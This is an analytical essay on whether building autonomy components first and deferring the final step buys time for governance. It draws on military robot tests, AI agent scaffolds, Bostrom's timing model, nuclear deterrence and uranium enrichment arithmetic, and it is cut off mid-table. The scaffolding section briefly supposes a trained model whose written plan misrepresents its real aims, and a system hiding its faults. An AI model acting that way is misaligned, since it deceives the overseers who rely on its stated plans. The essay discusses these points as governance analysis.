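# Building capability components first and deferring final autonomy: does it buy time for governance?

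## What the strategy proposes and how to test it

Some militaries and AI developers build a dangerous capability in parts. They develop and use the parts that raise little objection by themselves, such as software that drives a vehicle or recognises a target, and put off joining them into a system that acts without human approval. Supporters expect this to give governments time to decide whether anyone should take that last step, but critics suspect that once the parts exist, the step is too small for anyone to govern.

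A US military demonstration in October 2026 illustrates the strategy. *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026) describes four driverless vehicles searching a range at Fort Knox, Kentucky. While three waited, the fourth used satellite imagery to climb a hill, scanning the ground as it went, and stopped halfway up when it spotted a possible target. Two more vehicles moved up in support, and a simulated rocket strike hit a target about 300 yards away. The vehicles drove and searched on their own, but a human operator could review what they had found and decide whether to launch an explosive drone at it. *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that the operator "has to approve any type of engagement".

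US Marine special operators have tested a robot dog carrying a rifle, a smaller weapon with the same division of labour. TWZ's *Rifle armed robot dogs now being tested by Marine special operators* reports that the gun mount scans for people, vehicles and drones, locks on, and alerts an operator, who decides whether to engage.

### Terms

A *component* is a sub-capability, such as navigation, target recognition or code writing, that people can build and use without the finished autonomous system. The driving software at Fort Knox is one example. It comes from RACER, a program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm. Inside GNSS's *DARPA’s RACER Autonomy Stack Shows Ground Vehicles Can Navigate Without GPS* describes the software as a collection of algorithms, datasets and neural networks that engineers can move to any vehicle with suitable sensors.

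The *final step* is joining the components into a system that can pursue its task without human approval. At Fort Knox, it would mean letting the vehicles launch the explosive drone on their own. For weapons, this step turns a *semi-autonomous weapon* into an *autonomous weapon*. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a human operator has selected, whatever else it can do by itself. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action.

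That line is not entirely sharp. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) complained that the US Department of Defense had not explained what an operator must do to "select" a target. The operator might have to move a cursor over the target's image or, if there is only one group of targets, might just have to say "Go".

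The other terms are lengths of time. The *remaining gap* is how long an actor would need to complete the final step after deciding to take it. The *restraint period* is how long an actor able to take the final step chooses not to. *Response time* is how long outsiders need to detect the final step, decide what to do and act. Outsiders can be a rival state, a treaty body or a parliament trying to keep up with its own defence ministry.

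### The case for building the parts first, and the worry

The most practical argument is that the benefits arrive early. As of June, Ukraine's ground robots had carried out more than 50,000 supply and evacuation missions in 2026, according to a defence ministry count reported by Reuters in The Jerusalem Post's *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*. The robots take rations and ammunition into besieged cities and bring out the wounded, along a front where drones make almost any movement deadly. None of these missions needs a machine that chooses which people to shoot, and when the robots do carry guns, humans fire them by remote control. An army that refused to develop any of this until the world had agreed on autonomous weapons would have to send soldiers instead. There are civilian benefits too. DARPA presents RACER as a technology with both military and commercial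 uses, and as an opportunity for private investors.

Developers can also test each part separately. DARPA put the RACER software through eight experiments, the last of them at the Fort Irwin training center in California. In a vehicle that also fires by itself, a navigation error could put the gun in the wrong place, a risk that testing navigation alone avoids. Parts that pass their own tests may still fail in combination, so this argument applies better to the components than to the whole system.

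Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. An AI agent is a program in which a model takes actions, such as browsing the web or running code, to carry out a request. They sort agents by the user's role (operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer) and show how the same model with the same tools could work at any of these levels. If they are right, engineers can make a system more capable without settling how much it may do alone, and can leave that contested decision to politics. Gubrud and Altmann hoped for something similar from international law. They wanted states first to declare that they would forgo fully autonomous weapons, which would "buy time to avoid a runaway arms race" while negotiators worked out more detailed limits.

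But if autonomy is separate from capability, withholding the autonomy leaves the capability in place. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a safety framework might rank an agent that can earn money on its own as more dangerous than one that cannot, even though the risks are similar if the second agent needs only a simple approval from its user to do the same thing. They also list "rubber stamping" among the unsolved problems of the approver role, since a user who has stopped paying attention may approve almost anything. A critic quoted by Army Technology also objects to this kind of approval in military use, arguing that a human who can only veto a target the machine chose does not have meaningful control, which would require deliberating over every target before firing.

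This order raises a worry about timing, because politicians decide on autonomy only after the army has bought the vehicles, trained the crews and planned around them. Ukraine's Third Army Corps wants ground robots to replace about a third of its frontline troops by the end of 2026. Those robots still have human gunners, but a government that took up autonomy in 2027 would be deciding about a force that already depended on the robots. The only choice left by then may be whether a person still fires the weapons.

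### The gap test

Both sides are making a claim about time, which makes the dispute easier to test than most. The strategy leaves time for governance if

remaining gap > detection time + decision time + action time.

Detection time starts when the actor decides to take the final step and ends when outsiders have evidence they are willing to act on. Decision time covers the argument over what the evidence means and what to do about it. Action time then runs until the chosen measure has an effect, which could be a year for a trade embargo.

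Suppose an actor needs twelve months to finish. Inspectors notice after three months, governments debate for four more, and sanctions take another eight to work. The sanctions take effect at month fifteen, three months too late. Better inspection alone would not solve this, because even with instant detection, the sanctions would take effect only at month twelve, when the actor finishes. Governments would also have to decide faster or choose a quicker measure.

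Real estimates are rarely this precise, so a cautious analyst would compare the shortest plausible gap with the longest plausible response time and assume that the actor is hurrying. The answer can also change over time, because the gap can shrink as the components improve, and a comfortable margin may disappear within a year.

The detection term in the inequality is a problem when the final step is a change of software. Gubrud and Altmann thought it "virtually impossible" to verify that a weapon's software contains no autonomous option. They were more hopeful about detecting tests, because they expected militarily potent autonomous weapons to need extensive trials under full autonomous control, and trials on that scale are hard to hide. If so, the trials would lengthen the gap and give outsiders something to see. However, an actor losing a war might skip them and accept a weapon that works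 badly.

Gubrud and Altmann also proposed a "glass box", a recording device with openly published hardware and software. For each engagement, it would store a time stamp and a cryptographic fingerprint of the record, so that inspectors could later check whether a human had given the command. This evidence would be useful, but it would arrive after the attack, when the remaining gap has already ended. The prospect of exposure might deter an actor from taking the final step, which would lengthen the restraint period, but the device would not help outsiders respond before the system exists.

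### Holding back for a long time, finishing quickly

A long restraint period can coexist with a very short gap, since an actor might hold back from the final step for thirty years and still be able to finish it in an afternoon. Another might start on the final step at the first opportunity and need five years to complete it. Governments can use a long restraint period to negotiate, but the actor can end it without notice, and outsiders then have only the gap in which to respond.

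Ukraine shows how demand for full autonomy can grow without any change in the engineering work left to do. Its armed robots depend on radio and satellite links to their operators, above all on the Starlink satellite network, and Russia is working with China on cheaper ways to block it. Noone (2026), in *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine’s front line*, suggests full autonomy as a possible answer to jamming. Robert Tollast, a land warfare researcher at the Royal United Services Institute in London, told Noone that the Ukrainians were probably working hard on it and would probably solve it at scale. Successful jamming could therefore end a restraint period within weeks by making Ukraine want full autonomy more.

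Restraint and the gap therefore need different evidence. For restraint, the evidence is how long actors held back, the reasons they gave, and what made them stop holding back. For the gap, it is production rates, integration schedules, or trials in which somebody performs the final step. Feng and colleagues propose such a trial for AI agents. Evaluators first run the agent on a task with no user, then gradually add help until it succeeds. If the agent succeeds alone, the user's approval gave it permission but added nothing to its capability.

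Uranium enrichment offers the best measurements of a gap, because analysts can calculate breakout time, the time a state would need to produce enough weapon-grade material for one bomb. The history of countries that could have built a bomb but did not is evidence about restraint. The US Army's Future Combat Systems program can show how much work joining components takes. Weapons with switchable autonomy and experiments with scaffolds (the software that gives a language model tools, memory and a loop in which to act) can show how little work remains when the parts are already in place. Current attempts to withhold autonomy from AI systems are evidence about whether restraint holds under commercial and military pressure.

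### Four ways to hold back the final step

How long the gap is depends heavily on what is holding the final step back.

One possibility is that a part is missing. The gap then lasts at least as long as it takes to build the part or get it from someone who has built it. In September 2026, Noone reported that even drones with the latest machine vision struggled to cross the churned-up ground of Ukraine's no man's land. On 2 December, *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route* (Katola, 2026) reported an operation in which, according to the system's maker, AI did the driving. The operation shows that ordinary work on a component can supply a missing part without anyone having decided to build an autonomous weapon, though it does not show that the problem is solved everywhere along the front. A missing part is also easy to mistake for restraint, when the actor would have gone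 ahead if it could.

Alternatively, the part exists but someone else has custody of it. The gap is then the time the actor needs to recover it, seize it or make a substitute. Gubrud and Altmann suggested that a weapon should work only with codes held in physical keys, for which a named operator and commander would each be responsible. Such keys could stop a rogue crew, but they would not slow down a government that can order its own officers to use them. A foreign state therefore gains time only if the custodian is outside that government's reach. Starlink is outside Russia's reach, and in February 2026 it blocked Russian military use of its terminals. But Russia lost a link for remote control, and an army without such a link has more reason to want autonomy.

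With a software lock, the machine has all the parts, but a setting or a missing permission keeps them from acting together. The gap is the time needed to change the software and to trust the result. Gubrud and Altmann warned that the change itself could be as simple as throwing a switch. Ukraine's Droid TW, a tracked robot with a machine gun, comes close to this arrangement. Add-on equipment lets it detect, recognise and track targets autonomously, according to the defence ministry's description in Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Defence Ministry unveils AI-powered Droid TW combat robot* (2025). An operator fires the gun remotely from a tablet or gamepad. Connecting the tracker to the trigger might take an afternoon or a year of engineering, and nobody could tell which by looking at the robot from outside.

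Finally, there may be only a rule: a law, a treaty, a company policy or an order. Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026) describes how one Droid TW held a road junction against Russian attacks for 45 days in summer 2025, with its operator about 10 kilometres away. The defense analyst Olena Kryzhanivska told the magazine that Ukrainians oppose letting ground robots decide to kill, because civilians, including children and elderly people, still live where the army fights. Ukrainian officials said that humans would stay involved in such decisions.

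A rule of this kind can lengthen the restraint period, but it doesn't increase the time an actor would need to add the final autonomy after breaking it. It can still shorten the time regulators need to respond. Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", in which an independent body states the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer must renew the certificate whenever the agent's model, tools or environment change. If an agent acted above its certified level, regulators would not first have to debate whether anything was wrong. If they had also agreed on the penalty beforehand, they could decide in days instead of months.

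## Arguments from theory for and against holding back the last step

How much time the strategy buys for governance depends on how much work the developer leaves undone.

Suppose a dangerous system needs ten components, built one after another at 12 months each, and joining them takes another 3 months. Outsiders need 9 months to respond. A developer who builds all ten but doesn't join them is 3 months from a finished system, so the response comes 6 months too late. If the developer instead stops with two components unbuilt, the remaining work takes 12 + 12 + 3 = 27 months, which leaves outsiders 18 months to spare.

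Then better engineering tools make all the work four times faster. The 27 months shrink to less than 7, and the cautious developer now fails the gap test without having built anything new.

| Components left unbuilt | Gap at the old speed | Gap at four times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months (fails) | 0.75 months (fails) |
| One | 15 months (passes) | 3.75 months (fails) |
| Two | 27 months (passes) | 6.75 months (fails) |
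| Three | 39 months (passes) | 9.75 months (just passes) |

Even the left-hand column's estimates of the gap are generous, because they assume that the engineers build one component at a time. A rich developer could put a separate team on each missing component. The gap would then be 15 months whether two or all ten components were missing, and under 4 months with the faster tools.

Outsiders might also respond faster. If the same tools cut their response time to a quarter, from nine months to 2.25, the developer with two missing parts would pass again. But these tools would probably speed up detection, where analysts search through satellite images and shipping records, more than decisions, which can require parliamentary debate that software does little to shorten. Agreeing on penalties beforehand would save more time. If that cut the response from nine months to two, even the developer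 with all ten components would pass, at the old speed.

On these numbers, a developer who wants to leave others time should leave out a component that is slow to build, not just the final step of joining the components. But people would then lose whatever the missing component could have done by itself. For example, Ukraine could not run its supply robots without driving software. The best component to leave out would be slow to build and nearly useless outside the finished system, but there may be no such component.

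### What happens to the parts while the last step waits

AI components keep improving, whereas the example treats finished components as fixed. The overhang argument is based on this continued improvement. An *overhang* is capability that exists but is unused, so it can come into use suddenly when somebody adds a missing piece.

In 2023 the argument was about agents built on language models. Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. If they spent only millions on the scaffolds around those models, and scaffolds greatly affect what the whole system can do, then a modest investment in scaffolds would produce a large jump in ability. The jump would grow with every year that the models improved while work on agents was delayed. Developers who work on agents early make the easy improvements while the models are still weak, leaving fewer for later.

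Early work on agents also brings powerful AI closer, so the argument comes down to a trade. Suppose that speeding up agents costs the world one day now but gives back *r* days later, because the easy improvements are already gone. If a later day is worth *v* times as much as a day now, the trade pays when

*r* × *v* > 1.

*v* may be greater than one, because when systems are more powerful, researchers can study the failures they worry about instead of guessing at them, and governments pay more attention. If later days are worth twice as much, the trade breaks even when the world gets back half a day for each day lost. It is clearly good at nine tenths of a day and clearly bad at a fifth. Nobody has measured how much more later days are worth or how much of the lost time the world would get back.

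Even if the sum is positive, it is a weak reason to speed up agents on purpose, because successful agents attract money to AI as a whole, and some of that money goes into making the models stronger.

The argument also depends on somebody eventually taking the last step. If a company is about to release an agent anyway, building a similar one slightly earlier in a controlled setting adds little danger and gives everyone a warning. But building agents early would bring the danger forward without any benefit if a ban could hold for good, because the overhang would then never lead to a jump in capability. People often disagree about overhangs because they disagree about whether restraint can last.

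The gap test does not capture this problem because it gives the same result for a three-month gap whether the agent that follows is clumsy or highly capable. Governments have much more to prepare for if the agent is highly capable.

### Whether the last step stays separate

People who favoured early work on agents also expected scaffolded agents to be unusually safe. In a scaffold, the model writes out its plan in ordinary language and proposes steps that a person can check. A good scaffold also lets a weaker model do a given job, and a weaker model is less likely to be able to hide what it is doing.

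The case for scaffolds depends on what makes an agent pursue a goal. The model may be imitating a goal-directed person from the text it learned from. Developers may have produced the behaviour by fine-tuning, which is further training that adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make it better at some task. Or a programmer may have written the behaviour into the scaffold, using one prompt to state the goal and others to have the model make a plan and carry it out. Operators can read a scaffolded agent's plan and rewrite its goal, but they may not know what goal fine-tuning has produced. Supporters therefore proposed a norm that developers could fine-tune models to give honest and helpful answers, but should not train them to be effective at large tasks in the world.

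Critics answered that developers would train models to carry out long tasks on their own. Auto-GPT, a well-known early scaffold, did not work well, and training a model on long tasks in complicated environments looked like a faster way to get a working agent. Scaffolds might have been popular mainly because outsiders could not train the leading models themselves. A company that owns the model has less reason to build an elaborate scaffold around it. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" from seventy years of AI research was that general methods using more computation keep overtaking systems that rely on built-in human knowledge, and handmade scaffolds could be overtaken too.

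Supporters replied that readable systems can also use more computation, for instance by searching through many scaffolds that people can still understand. They noted that models did better when they wrote out their reasoning, in steps learned mostly from human writing, and that developers might accept some loss of performance to keep the text readable. But mixing the two methods would create a problem for both sides, because if training has given a model aims of its own, the plan it writes in the scaffold may misrepresent what it is doing.

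Holding back the last step is problematic whether agency comes from the scaffold or from training. If it comes from the scaffold, the last step is a separate piece of software that a developer can withhold, but anyone with access to the model can write another, so the delay is short. If agency comes from training, there may be nothing left to withhold once the model exists, so the decision has to come before training. That might help regulators, because few companies can afford large training runs, but it would mean giving up on building the capable part first and deciding about autonomy afterwards. Researchers can determine by experiment how far agency has moved into the weights.

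### The case for waiting late

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that waiting is worth most just after a system capable of artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists and before anyone deploys it at scale. AGI is AI that can do most of what people can do, though Bostrom deliberately leaves the term loose.

He starts from the interests of people alive now, and compares superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient who will die without it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without the technology. With it, medicine might hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. On these assumptions, launching at once raises life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone is below about 97 per cent, since a 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years averages out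 to 42 years.

That calculation compares launching now with never launching. If researchers can reduce the risk by working longer, some delay may be better than either, but people go on dying of ordinary causes in the meantime. In Bostrom's simplest model the best time to wait is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ].

Here *p*₀ is the risk of catastrophe today and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The annual death rate is *m*₀ = 1/40 before the launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best wait is zero.

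With a starting risk of 20 per cent, the formula gives a wait of about 2.6 years if safety work halves the risk every year. If it removes 90 per cent of the risk every year, the wait is only 1.3 years, because the work is soon done. If it removes 5 per cent a year, the best choice in the model is to launch immediately, because the extra safety isn't worth the deaths during the delay. Long waits make sense only when the rate of risk reduction is between these extremes, and mostly when the starting risk is very high.

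The conclusion about waiting late also depends on the assumption that safety work does not proceed at a steady rate. Before AGI exists, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which results will carry over. Afterwards, they can test the real system under controlled conditions and use it to speed up their own work. Bostrom assumes that once AGI exists, there is a burst of very rapid progress lasting weeks to months, then about a year of fast progress, then several years at roughly the pre-AGI pace, and very slow progress after that. For a wide range of starting risks, the best pause in his model lasts some months or a few years. In some scenarios, it is best to speed up the earlier stage to reach the burst sooner.

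The burst is plausible, but Bostrom assumes it rather than measuring it. If the finished system were good at hiding its faults, having it in the laboratory might help much less than he supposes. His choice to count only existing people also matters. He notes that his earlier work, which gave weight to future generations, found that very long delays could be justified if they made extinction less likely. He also thinks that if death rates changed sharply around the time AGI becomes possible, they would be more likely to rise than fall, for example because of new bioweapons or swarms of autonomous drones. He counts this as another reason to keep the pause fairly short.

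Bostrom's advice would put the developer in the invented example in the top row of the table, with only the last step held back. If he is right about the burst, that is the best position for safety research. It is also the worst for outsiders, who have almost no time to respond if the developer changes its mind. His pause is a restraint period, so it lasts only while the people in control want it to.

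The basic models have a single decision-maker who sets the launch date. Bostrom says that no such person exists, and he considers who might impose a pause in practice. A company that is ahead could spend its lead on extra precautions. This would need no new bureaucracy, but the pause would end when a competitor caught up, and he puts current leads at a few months. A government could enforce a longer pause, but if it exempted national security, the work might move to the military, where fewer people can see it. An international ban could remove that exemption but might become permanent.

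Bostrom lists an overhang among the ways a pause can backfire. Chips and algorithms may keep improving while development is paused, so that progress is explosive when it resumes. In an extreme case, the pause lasts until dangerous models can run on consumer hardware, and then nobody can govern them. If a pause comes too early, people may also decide that it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help.

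He also models a developer who does not know how risky the system is and tests it repeatedly during the pause. The developer launches early if the system keeps passing and waits if it keeps failing, which works better than any fixed delay. But he notes that the tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing to change the launch based on the results.

### Weapons kept in pieces

Nuclear strategists had been arguing about a similar idea for decades. In *The Abolition* (1984), the writer and disarmament activist Jonathan Schell proposed "weaponless deterrence", the oldest full version of the strategy. Schell wanted to abolish nuclear weapons without first setting up a world government. He saw that nobody could erase the knowledge of how to make them, so he proposed using it to deter rearmament. States would dismantle their weapons but keep regulated preparations for making new ones,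 so that "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation". If one state broke the agreement and began to rearm, the others would rearm too, and the cheat would gain nothing.

In *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (2010), Christopher Ford, a former US special representative for nuclear nonproliferation, traces the idea back to the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946, an early American plan for controlling atomic energy. The plan would have put dangerous nuclear plants under an international authority and spread them among several countries. The authority could not have defended a plant against the host country's army, but any government that seized the plants on its territory would have known that its rivals could seize the ones on theirs.

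Ford also describes a 1990 paper by two defence consultants, Ted Gold and Rich Wagner, that closely resembles the modern strategy. They suggested developing some weapons almost to the point of deployment and then putting them on hold. The possibility of finishing them would influence rivals, while the country could keep smaller forces in the field.

The political scientist Michael Mazarr worked on the version that depends most directly on components, publishing *Virtual nuclear arsenals* in 1995 and editing a book on the subject two years later. In the book, as Ford quotes it, nuclear states take their weapons apart, for example by removing warheads from missiles, but keep the missiles, guidance sets, warheads and fissile material. They could rebuild a few dozen weapons in days or weeks. A 1993 RAND Corporation study had described a slower and larger version, in which the major powers would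 keep a small number of actual weapons and the ability to make hundreds more, or even one or two thousand, within months.

US officials reached the same idea by another route. Ford (2009), in *Learning to Speak Disarmament in the Language of Security*, recalls that in 2007 they were comfortable dismantling more stored warheads because they expected to have a modern production complex that could make new ones quickly. He wondered whether the same reasoning could extend to having no warheads at all. Schell had relied on knowledge as the deterrent, but Ford thought deterrence would require equipment, materials and trained people kept ready for production. With knowledge alone, rearming would take an uncertain amount of time, and the prospect of it may not deter anyone.

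A review in The Peace Calendar, a peace movement publication, called Schell's plan a disappointment because it continued the policy of deterrence.

These plans differ from the modern strategy in what they want from the gap. A supporter of building AI components first usually wants the last step to take a long time. Under weaponless deterrence, each country wants its own last step to be quick, because its response to cheating is to rearm. What matters is how long the cheat would be alone with the weapon:

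time alone = others' detection and decision time + others' rebuilding time − the cheat's rebuilding time.

If both sides can rebuild faster, a cheat keeps the same lead, but the time for diplomacy disappears. Suppose both sides need 30 days to rebuild, and the victim needs 10 days to notice and decide to start. The cheat then finishes 10 days before the victim. If both sides need only 5 days to rebuild, the cheat still finishes 10 days ahead, but now does so before the victim has decided to start.

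### The race to reassemble

Holding back the last step could be extremely dangerous in a crisis. Ford (2010), in *Is “Weaponless Deterrence” Possible?*, summarises a criticism that goes back to strategists including Thomas Schelling, Herman Kahn and Kenneth Waltz. In the scenario, two hostile countries keep their weapons in pieces, and one sees trucks arriving at the other's assembly plant. The trucks might be there for maintenance, but waiting to find out could mean finishing second, so it starts assembling its own weapons as a precaution. The other country takes this as proof of hostile intent. Both are now racing to rearm, although neither may have wanted to.

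In a race to rebuild nuclear weapons, the country that finishes first has a reason to use them before the other catches up and the advantage vanishes. The country that is falling behind also has a reason to attack early. Before any nuclear weapon existed, a country might use conventional weapons to bomb what Ford calls "showstopper" targets, sites whose destruction could halt a country's rebuilding. Other countries might also join the race, since they would have reason to start rebuilding as soon as one did.

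Ford expects governments to compete, even in peacetime, over how fast they could rebuild their weapons. They would have an incentive to design weapons for quick assembly and to improve assembly methods. The agreement would then shorten the gap it was supposed to preserve. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Could Virtual Deterrence Actually Increase the Chances of Nuclear War* similarly argues that giving up the weapons and keeping only the knowledge might make nuclear war more likely.

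The main question in James Acton's *Virtual Nuclear Deterrence and Strategic Stability* (2016) is when states would have little incentive to rearm out of fear that an adversary might do so first. This is a demanding standard, because a country that sincerely intends to stay disarmed might still rearm if it thinks its neighbour is nervous.

One reply is to spread the sites out. If a country has many places where it can rebuild, no single attack can stop it, and it has less reason to rush when it sees something suspicious. Ford agrees that the need to survive an attack would push governments to build duplicate facilities in different places. But the United States had spent the years since the Cold War shrinking and consolidating its weapons complex, so it would have had to reverse that and pay for plants it hoped never to use. Dispersal also makes inspection harder, because inspectors have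 more places to watch.

Inspection is the other main reply. The RAND plan would support the arrangement with intrusive international inspections, and Schell wanted the agreement to define how ready each country could be. If inspectors can confirm within a day that the trucks are there for maintenance, the race may never start. But inspectors can shorten only the detection part of the response, and deciding what to do can take years. Ford, who had worked on Iran diplomacy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, complained in his 2009 talk that its board had taken three and a half years even to mention Iran's enrichment and reprocessing programme to the Security Council.

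Missile defences might also buy some time, because a country that can shoot down a cheat's first few missiles has longer to rebuild its own. But the cheat could use the same defences to protect itself from anyone trying to enforce the agreement, so Ford considers their effect ambiguous.

Scholars also disagree about how much winning the race would be worth. Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, argues that Schelling relied too heavily on the idea that a country with a handful of nuclear weapons could rule the world while nobody else had any. A few bombs might not be enough to conquer a large country with a strong conventional army, and they would probably unite much of the world against their owner. If leaders understood this, the race would be less tempting. In a real crisis they might not want to bet on it.

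Twenty-five years after his book, Schell accepted in *The Power of Abolition* that if a country such as Russia broke an abolition agreement, nobody could do anything to stop it except rearm, and that nations' ability to make nuclear weapons could never be entirely erased. He argued that the dangers of a world without nuclear weapons should be compared with those of the existing world, where thousands have already been built.

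The gap can also lengthen over time. The United States lost its ability to make plutonium pits, the cores of its nuclear weapons, when the Rocky Flats plant closed in 1989, and the first fully certified new pit was not ready until 2007. Ford uses such experience to argue that skills decay when nobody practises them and that legislators lose interest in paying for idle factories. He suspects that dictatorships would find it easier to keep up the effort. In that case, the gap would lengthen fastest in democracies, and the agreement would increasingly favour the countries most likely to break it.

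Ford still thinks the idea is useful while some finished weapons remain. A country that can make more warheads can keep fewer in storage, and if it loses a race to rebuild, it still has something to deter an attack. The race is most dangerous when no finished weapons remain, because the first few built would make the most difference.

Software eases some of these problems and worsens others. Copying a program is much cheaper than building a second bomb factory, so an army can easily keep copies in many places, and there may be no single site worth bombing. But software gives inspectors little to look at, and if the last step is only a change of settings, two armies could both take it within minutes of a false alarm.

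### When there is no last step

All these arguments depend on people recognising the last step when somebody takes it. In a 2012 essay for the Hoover Institution, the American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman doubted that people would recognise it. They expected lethal autonomous machines to arrive "incrementally, one small step at a time", and thought this would make the machines very hard to prohibit.

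One of their examples is a small armed robot that protects peacekeepers from snipers. At first it scouts ahead, looks for signs of enemy weapons and alerts an operator, who decides whether to fire. In the next version, the robot starts the attack itself unless the operator vetoes it. Then an enemy learns to jam or hack the communications link. The engineers respond by removing the link, so the robot has to rely on its own programming.

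Each change has an ordinary justification, so nobody ever needs to propose an autonomous weapon. The robot protects soldiers, the veto saves time, and cutting the link defeats jamming. Anderson and Waxman argue that militaries will often reduce the human role to solve some other problem, such as the speed of an incoming attack. Warships already had defences that could target missiles automatically while people only monitored them, because a human could not decide quickly enough when several missiles arrived at once.

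Their sequence has held up well. The rifle-carrying robot dog that US Marines have been testing works like the first version of the peacekeepers' robot, and jamming in Ukraine is creating demand for the last version. This is a serious problem for the gap test, because detection time starts when an actor decides to take the final step. If there is only a series of upgrades, outsiders have no such decision to detect, and politicians can approve every upgrade without voting on the result.

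Some of the steps are more distinct than the argument suggests, though. If an operator who must order each shot is distracted, nothing happens, but if the operator can only veto shots, a distraction may mean that somebody dies. An army moving from the first arrangement to the second would have to change its software and training, and a law passed beforehand could require political approval for the move. The harder case is when an operator must still approve every shot, as the law requires, but has one second to do it instead of a minute.

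Anderson and Waxman did not recommend that governments try to hold back the last step. They thought a treaty would fail, because states would not agree on what it prohibited and the most important military powers would have little interest in obeying it. They also thought autonomous weapons might eventually harm fewer civilians than frightened or vengeful soldiers do, and that a ban would rule out this benefit.

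But Anderson and Waxman were just as critical of waiting to see how the technology developed. By the time a system is finished, a government has settled the design, spent the money and perhaps staked its prestige on it, so its lawyers are likely to look for reasons to approve the weapon. Anderson and Waxman wanted legal and ethical review to begin during research and continue as each part developed, so that officials could still change the design. This is almost the reverse of building the components first and deciding about autonomy later.

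Their alternative depends heavily on the reviewing government. They wanted the United States to publish its principles and procedures for testing weapons, and to share results with close allies. They accepted that secrecy would limit what the United States could tell anyone else, so a rival government would have to take the most important results on trust.

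## Measuring the remaining gap: uranium enrichment and Iran

To estimate how long a country would need to enrich enough uranium for a bomb, outsiders have to know how much uranium it has, how enriched that uranium already is, and how fast its centrifuges can enrich it further. For years, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published such figures for Iran every quarter.

Natural uranium is 99.3 per cent uranium-238 and 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Most power reactors need fuel with about 5 per cent uranium-235, while weapon designers want more than 90 per cent. To raise the concentration, engineers turn the uranium into a gas and feed it through centrifuges spinning at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more. The slightly heavier uranium-238 moves toward the wall, leaving the gas near the axis richer in uranium-235. Each centrifuge enriches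 the gas only slightly, so engineers link many into a cascade and pass the enriched gas from one to the next.

The same centrifuges can produce reactor fuel or bomb material. An enrichment plant is therefore a component that a government can build, run and justify as part of its electricity supply without ever making a weapon.

### How much work is left

Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU). If a plant turns *F* kilograms of feed into *P* kilograms of product and *T* kilograms of waste, the work is

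SWU = *P*·*V*(*xp*) + *T*·*V*(*xt*) − *F*·*V*(*xf*), with *V*(*x*) = (2*x* − 1)·ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)).

Here *xp*, *xt* and *xf* are the fractions of uranium-235 in the product, waste and feed. *V* is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture gets purer in either direction. No uranium disappears, so the masses satisfy *F*/*P* = (*xp* − *xt*)/(*xf* − *xt*).

In May 2026 the physicist John Holdren, in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, worked through the case of one kilogram at 93 per cent, made from natural uranium with 0.3 per cent left in the waste. The feed comes to 0.927/0.004, or about 232 kilograms, and the work is

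2.225 + (230.75 × 5.771) − (231.75 × 4.885) ≈ 202 SWU.

If the country makes reactor fuel first, it needs 19.7 kilograms of 5 per cent uranium for each kilogram of 93 per cent uranium. Making that fuel takes about 144 SWU, and enriching it to 93 per cent takes only 58 more. About 71 per cent of the work is therefore done by the time the uranium is reactor fuel, and about 97 per cent by the time it reaches 60 per cent enrichment.

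| Starting material | Amount needed for 1 kg at 93% | Share of the work already done |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.7%) | 232 kg | 0% |
| Reactor fuel (5%) | 19.7 kg | 71% |
| Highly enriched (60%) | 1.55 kg | 97% |

The middle column shows why most of the work comes early. Enriching uranium mostly means removing uranium-238, and by 5 per cent enrichment more than nine tenths of the original material has gone. The later stages raise the percentage much further, but the centrifuges have far less gas to process.

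A civilian enrichment plant is also large by the standards of a weapons programme. A big power reactor needs about 146,000 SWU a year, and a simple bomb using 50 kilograms of 93 per cent enriched uranium needs about 10,000, so the centrifuges that fuel one reactor could make the material for about 15 such bombs a year. Before June 2025, Iran had an estimated capacity of 60,000 to 100,000 SWU a year. That was too little to fuel its only power reactor, at Bushehr, which runs on Russian fuel, but enough for at least six simple bombs a year. Holdren thinks Iran most likely wanted several things from its plants, including a weapon option and some insurance against Russia cutting off the fuel.

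### Two figures for the same stockpile

Just before the attacks of June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent. Goldston (2026), in *Iran's Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium*, calculates that Iran had spent about 55,330 SWU making it and needed only 564 more to bring it all to 90 per cent. Holdren puts the remaining work on almost the same stock at about 1,500 SWU, nearly three times as much.

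Most of the difference comes from the waste. Holdren assumes that the centrifuges keep extracting uranium-235 until only 0.3 per cent is left in the waste. Goldston gives no waste level, but 20 per cent reproduces the 564. At that level, 440.9 kilograms of feed gives 251.9 kilograms at 90 per cent and 189.0 kilograms of waste, so the work is

(251.9 × 1.758) + (189.0 × 0.832) − (440.9 × 0.081) ≈ 564 SWU.

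The two also aim at different grades, 90 and 93 per cent. Changing one assumption at a time shows how much each of them matters:

| Uranium-235 left in the waste | Work to reach 90% | Work to reach 93% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 564 SWU | 667 SWU |
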